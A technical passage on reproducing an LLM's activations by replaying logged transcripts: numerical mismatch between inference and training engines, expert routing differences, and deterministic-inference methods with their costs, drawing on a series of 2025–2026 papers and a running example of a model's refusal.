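Layer numbers can be off by one too. The Transformers library returns a list that starts with the token vectors before the first layer, so entry 16, counting from 0, is the output of the 16th layer. Someone who attaches hooks and numbers the layers from 0 would label the same vector as the output of layer 15.

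A wrong attention mask is easy to miss because all the tokens are correct. The mask is a list of ones and zeros that marks which positions the model may attend to. *Investigation of discrepancies between vLLM and Huggingface Llama 2 generation* (tbenthompson, 2023) traced a difference between programs to the first entry of this list, using a Llama 2 chat model and a request for an offensive joke. By default, the Transformers function for generating text masked the first token, while the function for a single forward pass did not. The script also used the start token for padding, which probably explains why the generation function masked it.

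| Mask | Probability of "I" | Probability of "Okay" | How the answer began |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token hidden | 47% | 30% | A refusal |
| All tokens visible | 14% | 61% | Agreement to tell the joke |

If a researcher had generated the refusal with one default and replayed it with the other, the activations would have come from a model that was about to comply, even though the text matched exactly.

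A forward pass over a long transcript can also run out of memory. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the logits for a transcript of 33,000 tokens take up about 10 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. The researcher can compute the logits a few thousand positions at a time, or split the whole pass into pieces that share a KV cache. Splitting the pass changes the tensor shapes, which may change the rounding.

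### How closely the probabilities match

Most measurements of replay come from reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own outputs by making the better ones more likely. A fast engine such as vLLM or SGLang generates the outputs, then a separate training engine processes the same tokens in parallel and computes how probable each one was. This is replay on a very large scale. Trainers care about any disagreement between the two engines' probabilities because it distorts the weight updates.

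*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) defines the gap for a token $a_t$ that follows the text $s_t$ as

$$\delta_t = \log \pi^{\text{train}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi^{\text{rollout}}(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where "rollout" stands for the engine that wrote the token and "train" for the engine that processed it again. If the first engine gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the second gave it 0.45, the gap is −0.105.

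The paper shows the gap in one sentence, "The problem states that there exist real numbers", which Qwen3-8B wrote with greedy decoding in bfloat16 while solving a competition problem. The two engines nearly agreed at most positions. After "states", however, the generating engine ranked "that" first, while the training engine gave a 56 per cent probability to a colon followed by a blank line. As with "I" and "To" in the refusal, the replayed vector at "states" would be a poor basis for explaining why the model wrote "that".

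In a training run with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the average size of the gap in each batch was small, but the largest gaps came close to 1.0. A gap of 1.0 means that one engine gave the token about 2.7 times the probability the other did. A small average therefore doesn't rule out a large gap at the token under study.

Even small gaps can ruin training. In the same paper, a mixture-of-experts model trained on text from vLLM reached a reward of 0.574 and then fell to 0.255, while the same setup with an engine built to remove the gap reached 0.753. An activation analysis would not necessarily fail as badly, because a replay happens only once, while training carries each error into the next set of weights.

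Part of a measured gap between generation and replay can come from how the probabilities are calculated. In a forum thread titled *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, a user generated text with a 1.5-billion-parameter model in vLLM and replayed it in Transformers. The probabilities differed by 0.56 percentage points on average and by 8.9 points at most. The word "not" had a probability of 51.2 per cent in vLLM and 54.8 per cent in the replay. When the user took the logits from inside vLLM and computed the log-probability with the replay's code, the result for "not" matched the replay exactly, so the user suspected vLLM's log-probability calculation.

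It seems at least as likely that the script never converted the logits to float32, since both recomputed values were exactly −0.6015625, a number that bfloat16 can represent. If the logits were between 16 and 32, dividing them by the temperature would have rounded them to steps of 0.125. That alone could account for the difference of 0.067 at "not". Step 4 of the procedure avoids this problem.

The gap also depends on how certain the model was. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, express the disagreement as a shift in log-odds, where the odds of a token are its probability divided by the probability of everything else. If the replay gives the token probability $p$, the original run gave it $q$, and the log-odds differ by $\varepsilon$, then

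$$\frac{p}{q} = p + (1 - p)\,e^{\varepsilon}.$$

Lowering a token's log-odds by 0.5 lowers its log-probability by 0.28 if $p = 0.5$, but by only 0.006 if $p = 0.99$. Yu, Zhao and colleagues found that the typical size of the shift in log-odds hardly depended on the model's confidence. Models are nearly certain of many of the tokens they write, so an average log-probability gap can make two runs look closer than they were. The difference in log-odds is a better measure of how far the logits moved.

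### Different experts for the same token

The gap is larger in mixture-of-experts models. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used SGLang to generate answers to 2,048 maths problems, about 20 million tokens in total, then processed the answers again in the training engine Megatron. They measured the disagreement between the two engines as a KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. For small gaps, the KL divergence is about half the average of $\delta_t^2$, so a typical gap can be calculated from it.

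| Model | KL divergence | Typical gap (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without experts | 0.00064 | 0.036 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with experts | 0.00154 | 0.055 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reusing the original expert choices | 0.00075 | 0.039 |

About 10 per cent of routing decisions differed between the engines. Because a token passes through many routers, only 6 per cent of tokens went through the same experts at every layer in both engines. The effect on the output is smaller than these figures suggest, because most swaps are between experts that nearly tied for the last selected slot, which has the least weight. But in a study of what a particular expert does, the replay would often use a different expert from the original run.

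For the last row of the table, Ma and colleagues logged which experts SGLang chose and made Megatron use the same ones. This removed most of the extra disagreement and reduced the number of tokens with very large gaps about tenfold. The replay still isn't exact, because Megatron recalculates how much weight each chosen expert gets.

Yang and colleagues did the same for a model with 122 billion parameters and also gave the trainer the exact tokens. Together, the two measures cut the average gap from 0.021 to 0.013. These figures include the effect of one training update between the runs, so the gap for unchanged weights may have been smaller. The record of expert choices used 1.5 KiB per token, with four bytes for each choice. It could be a quarter of that size, because one byte is enough to number the model's 256 experts per layer.

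Yu, Zhao and colleagues found that in models without experts, the differences in the logits stayed near the size of bfloat16 rounding. In models with experts, most differences were just as small, but a few were very large, and large differences became more common as the engines selected different experts at more layers.

None of these studies compared activations directly. A log-probability reduces the last layer's vector to one number, and different vectors can give the same number. The measurements show that replay usually comes close to the original run, but not how closely the activations match at a particular layer.

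### When the same tokens are not enough

The formula for an activation applies to an ordinary causal transformer run without interventions. In other cases, replaying the right tokens can give activations that differ from the original ones by more than rounding error.

The simplest case is steering, which adds a vector to the activations at some layer to change the model's behaviour. Suppose the server added $\alpha v$, a direction $v$ multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, after layer 12. A replay without steering still recovers the activations up to layer 12, because each layer's activations depend only on earlier layers. Right after layer 12, the original activations equal the replayed ones plus $\alpha v$. From the next layer on, the difference passes through attention and the MLPs, and the only way to recover the activations is to apply the steering again.

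To reproduce the steering, the researcher needs the steering vector, the layer, the strength and the steered positions. If the server steered only the decode steps, the first steered position was 21. The activations at position 20 came from the prefill, so the model chose "I" without steering. Banning words or forcing the output into a fixed format is less of a problem, because these methods change which token the engine picks but do not modify the activations.

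When a mixture-of-experts model limits how many tokens each expert can process, a token's routing also depends on other users' requests processed at the same time, which the transcript does not contain. A replay can follow the original routing only if the log records which experts processed each token.

Compressing the KV cache changes the keys and values that attention uses. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, tested a vLLM setup that stored both the weights and the KV cache in 8 bits. A replay in bfloat16 would use more precise keys and values than the model had when it generated the text. Using the same cache format helps, although a parallel pass may still use some keys before rounding them. Some compression methods delete the entries for tokens that seem unimportant. A replay with the full cache can then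 attend to tokens that were no longer available in the original run, so the two would differ even with exact arithmetic.

Models with recurrent layers need more care. These layers keep a fixed-size summary, called the state, and update it as tokens arrive instead of storing keys and values for every token. According to *FrontierReplay* (2026), Qwen3.5 has three recurrent layers for every attention layer, and Falcon-H1 runs both kinds side by side in each block. In exact arithmetic the state depends only on the tokens so far, so the formula still holds. But *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) explains that a common type of recurrent layer updates its state 64 tokens at a time in prefill and one token at a time in decode. The two methods round at different points, and each rounding error carries over into the state used for the next token.

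In some newer designs, prefill and decode are mathematically different. *ParaTTT* (2026) describes layers that keep learning as they process text. Decode calculates each update exactly, while prefill approximates the updates in a few rounds so that it can work in parallel. On sequences longer than the roughly 4,000 tokens used in training, the two gradually diverged, and extra rounds removed only part of the difference. The approximate prefill also predicted text better than the exact method, so a replay would examine a slightly better model than the one that wrote the text.

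Bugs can break the causal restriction. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) found that an implementation of Zamba2, another model with recurrent layers, sums its states over the wrong index when it processes long text in chunks. Later chunks can then influence earlier ones. In a replay, the end of an answer could change the activations at its beginning, which could not happen during generation because the end had not been written yet. The first chunk is not affected, so a test on a short transcript would not reveal the bug.

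### Weights that changed along the way

Replaying a transcript from a training run may require several versions of the model. In RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a system for reinforcement learning, the engines keep generating text while the trainer updates the weights, so different turns of one agent's task can come from different versions. Ma and colleagues mention that the weights can even change partway through a response, in which case the log needs a version number for each stretch of tokens. If the engine kept its old cache after an update, the later tokens also depended on keys and values from the earlier weights, and no single version can reproduce that mixture.

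Li and colleagues offer a way to tell changed weights from ordinary noise. Writing $\theta$ for the current weights, $\theta_{\text{old}}$ for those that produced the text, $p$ for the replay's probability and $q$ for the original one, they split the gap in two:

$$\log p_{\theta} - \log q = \underbrace{(\log p_{\theta} - \log p_{\theta_{\text{old}}})}_{\text{changed weights}} + \underbrace{(\log p_{\theta_{\text{old}}} - \log q)}_{\text{engine}}.$$

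Suppose the log records a log-probability of −0.70 for a token, a replay with the current weights gives −1.10, and a replay with the old weights gives −0.72. Of the −0.40 gap, the change in weights accounts for −0.38 and the engine for −0.02. Calculating this split requires the old weights, so anyone who may want to replay transcripts later should keep the checkpoints as well as the logs.

### Reading text that another model wrote

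Researchers who don't have the original weights can run the transcript through a similar model instead. Outsiders studying a closed model have no other option, because its owner does not release the weights. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) tested running one model's text through another in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*.

Researchers gave Qwen3-14B and OLMo3-7B-Think captions of 1,024 images, without the images themselves, and asked each model to imagine the scene. At each token of the answers, the researchers checked whether captions with similar activations belonged to images that a vision model also represented as similar. They called the degree of agreement "alignment". When Qwen3 processed its own answers, alignment changed in recognisable phases as the model wrote a generic opening, repeated the prompt, recalled facts and finally described the scene.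 This pattern disappeared when either model processed the other's answers.

The content of the text also mattered. When Qwen3 processed its own text, alignment kept rising as Wang and colleagues averaged over more tokens of an answer. When it processed OLMo3's text, alignment rose and then fell. The researchers suspect that false statements in OLMo3's text, such as one placing Dublin's Poolbeg power station in Ontario, conflicted with information encoded in Qwen3. OLMo3's alignment, however, was higher on Qwen3's text than on its own. Processing text with a different model can therefore make a measurement look better or worse.

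With the same weights and tokens, an ordinary transformer computes the same activations whether it wrote the text or received it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the phases depend on how a model processes its own generated tokens, but their experiment changed the weights of the reader, and the formula predicts different activations whenever the weights differ. Their result therefore need not mean that writing a text leaves something in the activations that reading it would not. In another of their experiments, which fits this view, they inserted the phrase "Let me recall what I know" at the start of an answer that Qwen3 had written without it, and alignment still rose sharply.

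The comparison involved only two models, which differ in size and training, so it provides little evidence about more similar models, such as two versions of the same chat model. But if the programmer's refusal came from a closed model, running it through Qwen3 would show how Qwen3 represents another model's refusal, not whether the original model had misread the word "kill".

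## Making inference deterministic

Software controls where a kernel splits a long sum and the order in which it adds the pieces, so it can also fix both in advance. Engineers call this deterministic inference, but they use the term for guarantees of very different strength, and a server can offer one of these guarantees and still be unable to reproduce the refusal.

### Four guarantees

| Guarantee | What can change without changing the result | When an exact rerun needs it |
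|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Nothing: the engine processes an identical batch from the same state | Always |
| Batch invariance | The other requests, and how the engine cuts up the text | When other people use the server, or when one prefill has to match many decode steps |
| Agreement across GPU counts | How many GPUs share each layer | When the rerun uses more or fewer GPUs |
| Agreement across GPU types or engines | The hardware or the program | When, say, vLLM on an H100 wrote the text and Transformers on an A100 replays it |

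Most engines already have repeatability. In Patodiya's agent experiments, for example, every run without caching repeated exactly.

Live capture requires none of these guarantees, because there is no second run to match. Regenerating the refusal on a busy server requires batch invariance, plus the original seed if the server was sampling. Repeatability is enough if both runs use a private server that handles one request at a time with caching off.

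A replay already has the tokens, so it needs guarantees only when its activations must match the originals bit for bit. Explaining why "I" narrowly beat "To" requires such a match, but the probe for violence does not. Even at position 20, an exact match requires batch invariance, because the replay processes the question together with the refusal, whereas the server first processed the question before the refusal existed. If the replay also moves from vLLM on several GPUs to Transformers on a single GPU of another type, it needs all four guarantees.

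None of them covers software updates. Thinking Machines note that another version of PyTorch may return a different value for the same multiplication, so an operator who wants to reproduce outputs exactly at a later date has to keep the original software version.

The input must also stay the same, and it can change without anyone noticing. Llama 3.2's chat template normally inserts the date into the system prompt. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that when their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6 per cent of prompts seemed to give different outputs on different GPUs for this reason alone. A researcher who resends the programmer's question a week later could have the same problem.

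### Batch-invariant kernels

Most steps in a forward pass treat each number separately, so the batch doesn't affect them. Thinking Machines identify three steps that need special kernels because they add up many numbers: normalization, matrix multiplication and attention.

Normalization is the easiest operation to make batch-invariant. RMSNorm needs the sum of the squares of a vector's entries, and the usual kernel assigns each row of the batch to one core, which computes the whole sum. When there are more rows than cores, each core takes several rows in turn, and the order of addition within a row stays the same. If there are fewer rows than cores, a batch-invariant kernel can leave the spare cores idle instead of splitting the rows. This adds little time because a small batch is quick to normalize.

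A matrix multiplication kernel divides the output into tiles and gives each tile to a core. A 1,024 by 1,024 output makes 64 tiles of 128 by 128, which leaves 50 cores idle on the version of NVIDIA's H100 that has 114. A batch-invariant kernel uses one compiled configuration for every batch size, instead of splitting sums or switching instructions to keep all the cores busy.

How much speed this loses depends on the shape of the matrices. Thinking Machines' kernels were about 20 per cent slower than NVIDIA's library. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kernels on a multiplication from Llama-3.1-8B and found a peak speed 63 per cent lower than the library's. The worst case in *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 36 times as long as the standard kernel. The slowdown is greatest when the output is small and the sums are long, because there are few tiles to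 share out and each takes a long time.

Attention is harder because it also adds over earlier tokens, and an engine can divide those tokens in several ways. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens already in the cache and 48 new ones. If it handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. Without a cache, the same 128 tokens would fill exactly four blocks, and the sums would run in a different order. Thinking Machines avoids this by writing the new keys and values into the cache first, so the kernel always reads one continuous list.

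The other difficulty arises in decode, where each request has only one new token. To keep the cores busy, the kernel has to split the list of earlier tokens between them, usually into pieces of equal size. Suppose it always makes four pieces, and compare how position 600 gets its sum when the model writes that token and when a replay processes a 1,000-token transcript at once.

| How the kernel splits the list | Pieces at position 600 in decode | Pieces at position 600 in the replay |
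|---|---|---|
| Four equal pieces | 150, 150, 150, 150 | 250, 250, 100 |
| Pieces of 256 | 256, 256, 88 | 256, 256, 88 |

In the replay, the kernel cuts all 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250, and position 600 can use only the first 600 tokens. If only the number of pieces is fixed, the order of addition therefore changes with the length of the text. Fixing the size of the pieces keeps the order the same, because the cuts then fall in the same places however long the text is.

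With kernels like these, Thinking Machines made a training engine's replay bitwise identical to the run that generated the text. The KL divergence between the two stayed at zero throughout reinforcement learning, so a replay can be exact even though it uses prefill and the original run used decoding.

New kernels can easily undo batch invariance. Language-model agents now write many of them, and developers usually test them for speed and approximate agreement with a reference. In *God Does Not Play Dice*, Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) examined 83 published kernels written by agents and found that 19 gave results that depended on the batch. When they added a check for batch invariance to the agents' testing loop, the share of kernels that passed rose from 67.6 to 91.9 per cent, and the kernels kept 91.8 per cent of their average speed-up.

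### The deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM

SGLang gained a deterministic mode within two weeks of Thinking Machines' post. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that kernels alone were not enough, because SGLang also cuts long prompts into chunks. With two prompts of 6,000 tokens each and a limit of 8,192 tokens per pass, the first pass would normally take the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. If attention works in pieces of 2,048 tokens, that cut falls 144 tokens into a piece, and its position depends on the length of another user's prompt. In deterministic mode, SGLang cuts the second prompt after 2,048 tokens instead.

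SGLang's deterministic mode also covers random sampling. It calculates the random values from the seed with a hash function, so they don't depend on the batch. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the seed is 42 by default. To measure how often the model refuses a question, a researcher therefore has to send a different seed with each request, or every answer will be the same.

LMSYS tested the mode with 50 trials under changing batch conditions. Prompts that shared a long opening produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. With the two faster attention kernels, deterministic mode took 24 to 46 per cent longer, with an average of 34 per cent. Thinking Machines' earlier demonstration took 62 per cent longer, needing 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short answers. These figures measure added time, whereas those below measure lost throughput;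 a run that takes 34 per cent longer processes about 26 per cent fewer tokens per second.

When SGLang's deterministic mode launched, it supported only dense models split across at most two GPUs, and prefix caching worked with only one attention kernel. The current documentation includes a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, among its examples and lists four attention kernels that support prefix caching.

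vLLM's equivalent is still in beta. An operator turns it on by setting `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT` to 1 before starting the server. An earlier version of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* required an NVIDIA H100 or a newer GPU. The current vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page extends support back to the A100's generation and adds AMD and Intel hardware, while vLLM Ascend's *Batch Invariance* covers two lines of Huawei chips. The developers have tested the mode on models from about 20 families, including Llama 3, Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, GPT-OSS and Gemma 2, and on a few quantized models.

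The mode also replaces the atomic additions in vLLM's LoRA kernel, which had made fine-tuned models' outputs unrepeatable even on an idle server. The kernel now splits each sum into eight fixed parts and adds them in a fixed order. When several GPUs share a layer, vLLM adds their results in a fixed order too, though changing the number of GPUs can still change the result. For one Granite model, the validation omits the test that compares decode with prefill, whose results must match for an exact replay.

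Switching on vLLM's batch-invariant mode does not guarantee reproducible outputs, so an operator should send the same prompts to the actual server at different loads and compare the results. In *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tried the first version of the code on several small models, and the outputs of all of them still varied with the batch. They did not test the model for which the developers had reported success. Later, in *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, monishver11 examined a vLLM test that compares text generated with and without speculative decoding. With the mode on, the test sometimes failed on NVIDIA's L4 GPU, although it passed on other hardware.

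vLLM's documentation gives no figures for the cost. Zhao and colleagues measured version 0.25.0 with three large models and found that the mode reduced throughput by up to 74 per cent. For a batch of 32 requests, one decode step took 88.4 milliseconds instead of 19.4, mostly because of matrix multiplication. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, vLLM can now adapt its tiles to the batch size even in this mode, which may have reduced the cost since.

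### Fast kernels with a check or a fixed shape

Gond and colleagues object that batch-invariant kernels slow down every request, including those nobody will rerun. In their main example, SGLang handled ten requests at 845 tokens per second, and adding an ordinary eleventh request raised this to 931. If the eleventh request needed determinism, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell to about 415 tokens per second, a loss of 56 per cent.

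That figure comes from a lightly loaded server running a pre-release version of the mode. When the same researchers processed 4,096 requests in bulk, the loss was between 24 and 36 per cent. The objection still stands, though, because the loss also affects the ten other users, who didn't want the guarantee.

LLM-42, their alternative, generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels and checks them afterwards. It processes each prompt separately from other requests, which makes the first token of the answer reproducible. Suppose that token is "I" and the fast kernels add three more tokens to the refusal. LLM-42 then processes all four tokens again in a pass that always has the same shape, so its sums always run in the same order. If this pass produces the same tokens, LLM-42 keeps them. If the third token differs, LLM-42 keeps the first two, takes the third from the checking pass and continues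 from there. It also replaces the cached keys and values with those from the checking pass, because the cache can contain rounding differences even when the tokens match.

LLM-42 checks 32 to 64 tokens at a time. Checking more tokens at once makes each check more efficient but wastes more work when a token fails. LLM-42 recomputed about 7 per cent of its tokens when it checked 32 at a time and 46 per cent when it checked 256. When one of eleven requests was deterministic, it produced 911 tokens per second, 2 per cent below the normal speed.

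Evidence on LLM-42's speed is mixed when every request needs determinism. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and 6 per cent slower in the other. Zhao and colleagues found it slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The choice of model may explain part of the disagreement. Gond and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, while Zhao and colleagues found that the share of rejected tokens was 18 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 45 per cent for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The larger model is a mixture of experts, and rounding can change which experts it selects.

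MarginGate, another system that Zhao and colleagues describe, saves computation by checking a token only when the choice between tokens was close enough for rounding to reverse it. The threshold for a close choice is hard to set. In Khan and Kumar R's tests of a small model, the two leading logits were never more than 0.375 apart where a text first diverged, so a threshold of 0.5 would have caught every case. Other models may need a higher threshold. Skipping a check could also leave rounding differences in the cache, which would change the activations even if the tokens matched.

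CoRun, from Zhao and colleagues, avoids checking by controlling the shape of each computation. Most fast kernels are position-invariant, meaning a row gets the same result anywhere in a batch if the batch size is fixed. CoRun therefore processes each prompt by itself and pads every decode batch to 256 rows, however many requests are active. It also stops attention from splitting its sums during decode and ties the random numbers to the request.

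This gave 15 to 324 per cent more throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode and cut the decode step from 88.4 to 32.6 milliseconds. CoRun works best on a busy server. With a single active request, it was slower than the batch-invariant mode once the padding exceeded 64 rows. Zhao and colleagues support the guarantee with a proof, but they tested it on only 32 prompts for each of three models, with at most eight new tokens per prompt. The log-probabilities matched exactly in those tests.

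Batch-invariant kernels have two advantages for activation analysis that these speed comparisons leave out. First, they cover every request, whereas LLM-42 saves most of its time by covering only the requests that a client marks in advance, and nobody would have marked the programmer's question. Second, batch-invariant kernels can make prefill match decode. LLM-42 and CoRun can regenerate the refusal exactly, but they let prefill and decode round differently, so a replay in one long pass may differ from the original. To get the exact activations, the researcher would have to regenerate the answer with recording switched on. With LLM-42, the recording should come from the checking pass, because the vectors from the fast pass can change with the batch.

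### Different numbers of GPUs

Batch-invariant kernels stop helping when the number of GPUs changes. Suppose a layer has to add four numbers. One GPU working from left to right computes

$$((a + b) + c) + d,$$

while two GPUs that each take half of the numbers compute

$$(a + b) + (c + d).$$

*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training–Inference Mismatch* solves this by adding numbers in the same tree order however many GPUs are used. A single GPU adds the numbers in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. With several GPUs, each computes one branch of the tree, and they combine the branches in the order a single GPU would use.

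The paper tested Qwen3-8B in 12 configurations that combined three batch sizes with one, two, four or eight GPUs. On competition problems, the ordinary engine gave an average of 12 different outputs per problem. Batch-invariant kernels reduced this to 7.9, and adding the tree reduced it to one. With both, answers took 22 to 63 per cent longer than with the ordinary engine. vLLM has since adopted a similar tree in its recipe for training the Kimi K3.1 model.

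*Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (November 2026) presents Unimatch, which removes the need for a shared order. Where possible, Unimatch has each GPU compute complete outputs, so the GPUs only have to put their results side by side. Elsewhere, it converts the numbers to integers before adding them. As integers, the 256, 1 and 1 from the earlier example always add up to 258, and the program only has to round when it converts the total back. Since activations are rarely whole numbers, Unimatch first multiplies them by a scale that each GPU can compute without the numbers on the others.

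In the main test, vLLM generated 16.6 billion tokens with Qwen3-30B-A3B over 300 training steps, and the training engine Megatron reprocessed them with the work divided differently between GPUs. The log-probabilities were bitwise identical for every token, whereas 88.2 per cent of them differed with the unmodified engines. In separate tests, the outputs of individual operations also matched in every configuration. Across the two models tested, a training step took between 2 per cent less and 4 per cent more time than usual. A rival system, VeXact, took 7 to 11 times as long as usual because its generating engine could not divide the model between GPUs.

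These results suggest that exact replay in a second engine need not be slow, though adopting it would take a lot of work. Unimatch consists of about 43,000 lines of code for one generation of NVIDIA GPUs. It uses extra memory and needs settings for each model, and any new operation whose result depends on the order in which numbers are added needs a new kernel in both engines.

The same paper shows that removing most of the differences may not be enough, because a partly deterministic setup can be almost as noisy as an ordinary one. The researchers took two identical replays and, in one of them, changed one number in the first layer, for one token, by a single rounding step. The log-probabilities of the following tokens then differed 69 to 91 per cent as much as they normally do between the two engines. Even with batch-invariant kernels on, switching from four GPUs to two left 98 per cent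 of the normal difference. The model is a mixture-of-experts model, which probably makes it more sensitive than a model without experts.

### Different types of GPU

Two types of GPU can give different results even for a single matrix multiplication. Vendor libraries use different kernels on different chips, and the tensor cores that do most of the matrix arithmetic round differently from one generation to the next, in ways NVIDIA does not document.

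Computing in float32 makes such disagreements much smaller. Yuan and colleagues proposed LayerCast, which stores the weights in bfloat16 and converts them to float32 for each multiplication. According to Cooper and colleagues, this reduced the share of problems with differing outputs to below 3.4 per cent and used 34 per cent less memory than running everything in float32. But when Cooper and colleagues ran seven test multiplications through LayerCast on an A100, an L40S and an H100, none gave the same bits on all three. The largest differences were a few millionths of the size of the output, which is rarely enough to change a token but means the activations are not bitwise identical.

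Cooper and colleagues' system, ReproFuse, uses only basic multiply-and-add instructions, whose rounding follows a published standard on every chip. It also chooses its kernel settings from the shape of the matrices alone. Many programs instead time several settings on the local GPU and keep the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues tested this approach on three GPUs, the fastest settings were the same on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on one GPU changed the choice for one shape, so restarting such a program could change its rounding.

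ReproFuse gave identical bits for all seven test multiplications on the three GPUs and ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. Attention and normalization still use the engine's ordinary float32 code, whose results could differ between GPUs. ReproFuse also uses one group of settings for small batches and another for passes of more than about 64 tokens, so a replay of a long transcript would use different settings from the decode steps that generated it.

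Doing all the arithmetic in integers removes the dependence on hardware. Karim (2026), in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, converted a model with half a billion parameters to integers and ran it on an Apple laptop chip and an AMD server processor. The logits were identical, which anyone can confirm by comparing hashes of the output. A large model split between three machines also gave exactly the same result as on one.

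Karim's method is slow, taking 11.4 seconds for a single pass over 512 tokens with the small model. The integer version is also a slightly different model. Its most likely next token matched the floating-point reference at 509 of the 512 positions, and the other three were near-ties. The method would be a good way to publish an experiment that others can check to the last bit, but it would not reproduce a refusal that an ordinary server had generated.

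### Turning determinism on afterwards

Every method described here has the same problem. Suppose the operator reads the refusal in the log and then switches on vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The new kernels add in a fixed order, which may differ from the order the server used when the programmer asked the question. At position 20, where "I" and "To" were almost tied, the fixed order might put "To" ahead, and the server would then give a helpful answer every time. A thousand identical answers could make the refusal look like a logging error, even though they all repeat the same rounding. If the fixed order puts "I" ahead, the refusal returns, but the activations still come from a new run with slightly different numbers.

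If the original run was not deterministic, the logged tokens are the only link between it and a replay. Replaying them in a deterministic mode gives the same activations each time, which makes later experiments easier to compare, but it cannot show how far those activations are from the original ones. An operator who wants exact reruns has to turn the mode on before the conversations start and record the setting and software versions with each log.

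The costs in the table come from different models, hardware and workloads, so they give only a rough idea of which method is fastest.

| Method | What stays the same | Reported cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Results in any batch | Up to 74% of throughput in version 0.25.0 | Other GPU counts, GPU types and software versions |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Results in any batch | 34% more time on average at launch; 56% of throughput in one lightly loaded test | Other GPU counts, GPU types and software versions |
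| LLM-42 | Output of marked requests in any batch | 2% of throughput with one marked request in 11; much more when all are marked | Unmarked requests; replay in one pass |
| MarginGate | Chosen tokens, if the threshold is high enough | Fewer checks than LLM-42 | Possible rounding differences in the cache |
| CoRun | Output in any batch | 15–324% more throughput than vLLM's mode | Slow on a quiet server; replay in one pass |
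| Tree of additions | Results in any batch on one, two, four or eight GPUs | 22–63% more time | Other GPU types |
| Unimatch | Results across two engines and different divisions between GPUs | From 2% less to 4% more time per training step | Other GPU types; new kernels for new operations |
| LayerCast (float32) | Most outputs, but not every bit | Reads weights at float32 size | Rare near-ties |
| ReproFuse | Matrix multiplications on three GPU types | 1.17–3.1 times as fast as LayerCast | Attention and normalization; long replays |
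| Integer arithmetic | Every bit, on any processor tested | 11.4 seconds for 512 tokens with a very small model | Runs a slightly different model |

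## Checking that a replay matches the original run

A replay produces activations even if the transcript lacks the system prompt or the weights have changed since the original run. To catch such errors, the researcher has to compare the replay with data saved from that run. The possible tests depend on what was logged.

| What the log contains | Test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens from greedy decoding | How often the logged token is the replay's top choice | Differences too small to change a token |
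| Tokens from random sampling | How improbable the logged tokens are in the replay | Errors that leave the average probability unchanged |
| Log-probabilities | The gap at every token | Differences that don't affect the logged token's probability |
| Tokens and the sampling seed | Token-DiFR | Small errors in short answers |
| Activation fingerprints | Activation-DiFR or TOPLOC | Errors in choosing tokens |

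### Tokens alone

After a greedy run, the logged token should nearly always have the highest logit in the replay. Some mismatches are normal. *MarginGate* (2026) found that a change of batch size alone can alter about 1 per cent of tokens, counting only positions where the preceding text is the same in both runs, as it always is in a replay. At that rate, a 500-token answer would have about five mismatches. Twenty-five would suggest a wrong input or different weights, although moving to another engine can also raise the rate. The size of each mismatch also matters, because a logged token whose logit is 0.06 below the highest is nearly tied with it, while a gap of 3 needs another explanation.

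Karvonen and colleagues used greedy decoding to audit five companies that served Llama-3.1-8B in November 2025. They sent each company 2,000 prompts and replayed about 500,000 tokens of its output on their own copy of the model. They measured how much the output disagreed with the replay, then compared this with the disagreement for their own 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions. Groq was close to the 16-bit version, and SiliconFlow was close to the 8-bit version, as advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. Replaying one of their transcripts with the current template would therefore give activations for the wrong prompt, and this test could reveal the mismatch.

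Sampled tokens are often not the top choice, so the test has to measure how improbable they are. Cross-entropy is the average of $-\log p$ over the logged tokens, where $p$ is the probability the replay gives each one. For Llama-3.1-8B, Karvonen and colleagues measured a cross-entropy of 0.50 to 0.51 on every correct setup, 0.56 with 4-bit weights, and 0.62 when the temperature was 1.1 instead of 1.0. The average also depends on the text, so a list of consecutive numbers scores lower than a list of random ones even if the model sampled both correctly. A researcher can allow for this by computing the entropy of the replay's distribution at each position, which is the expected value of $-\log p$ there if the replay is correct.

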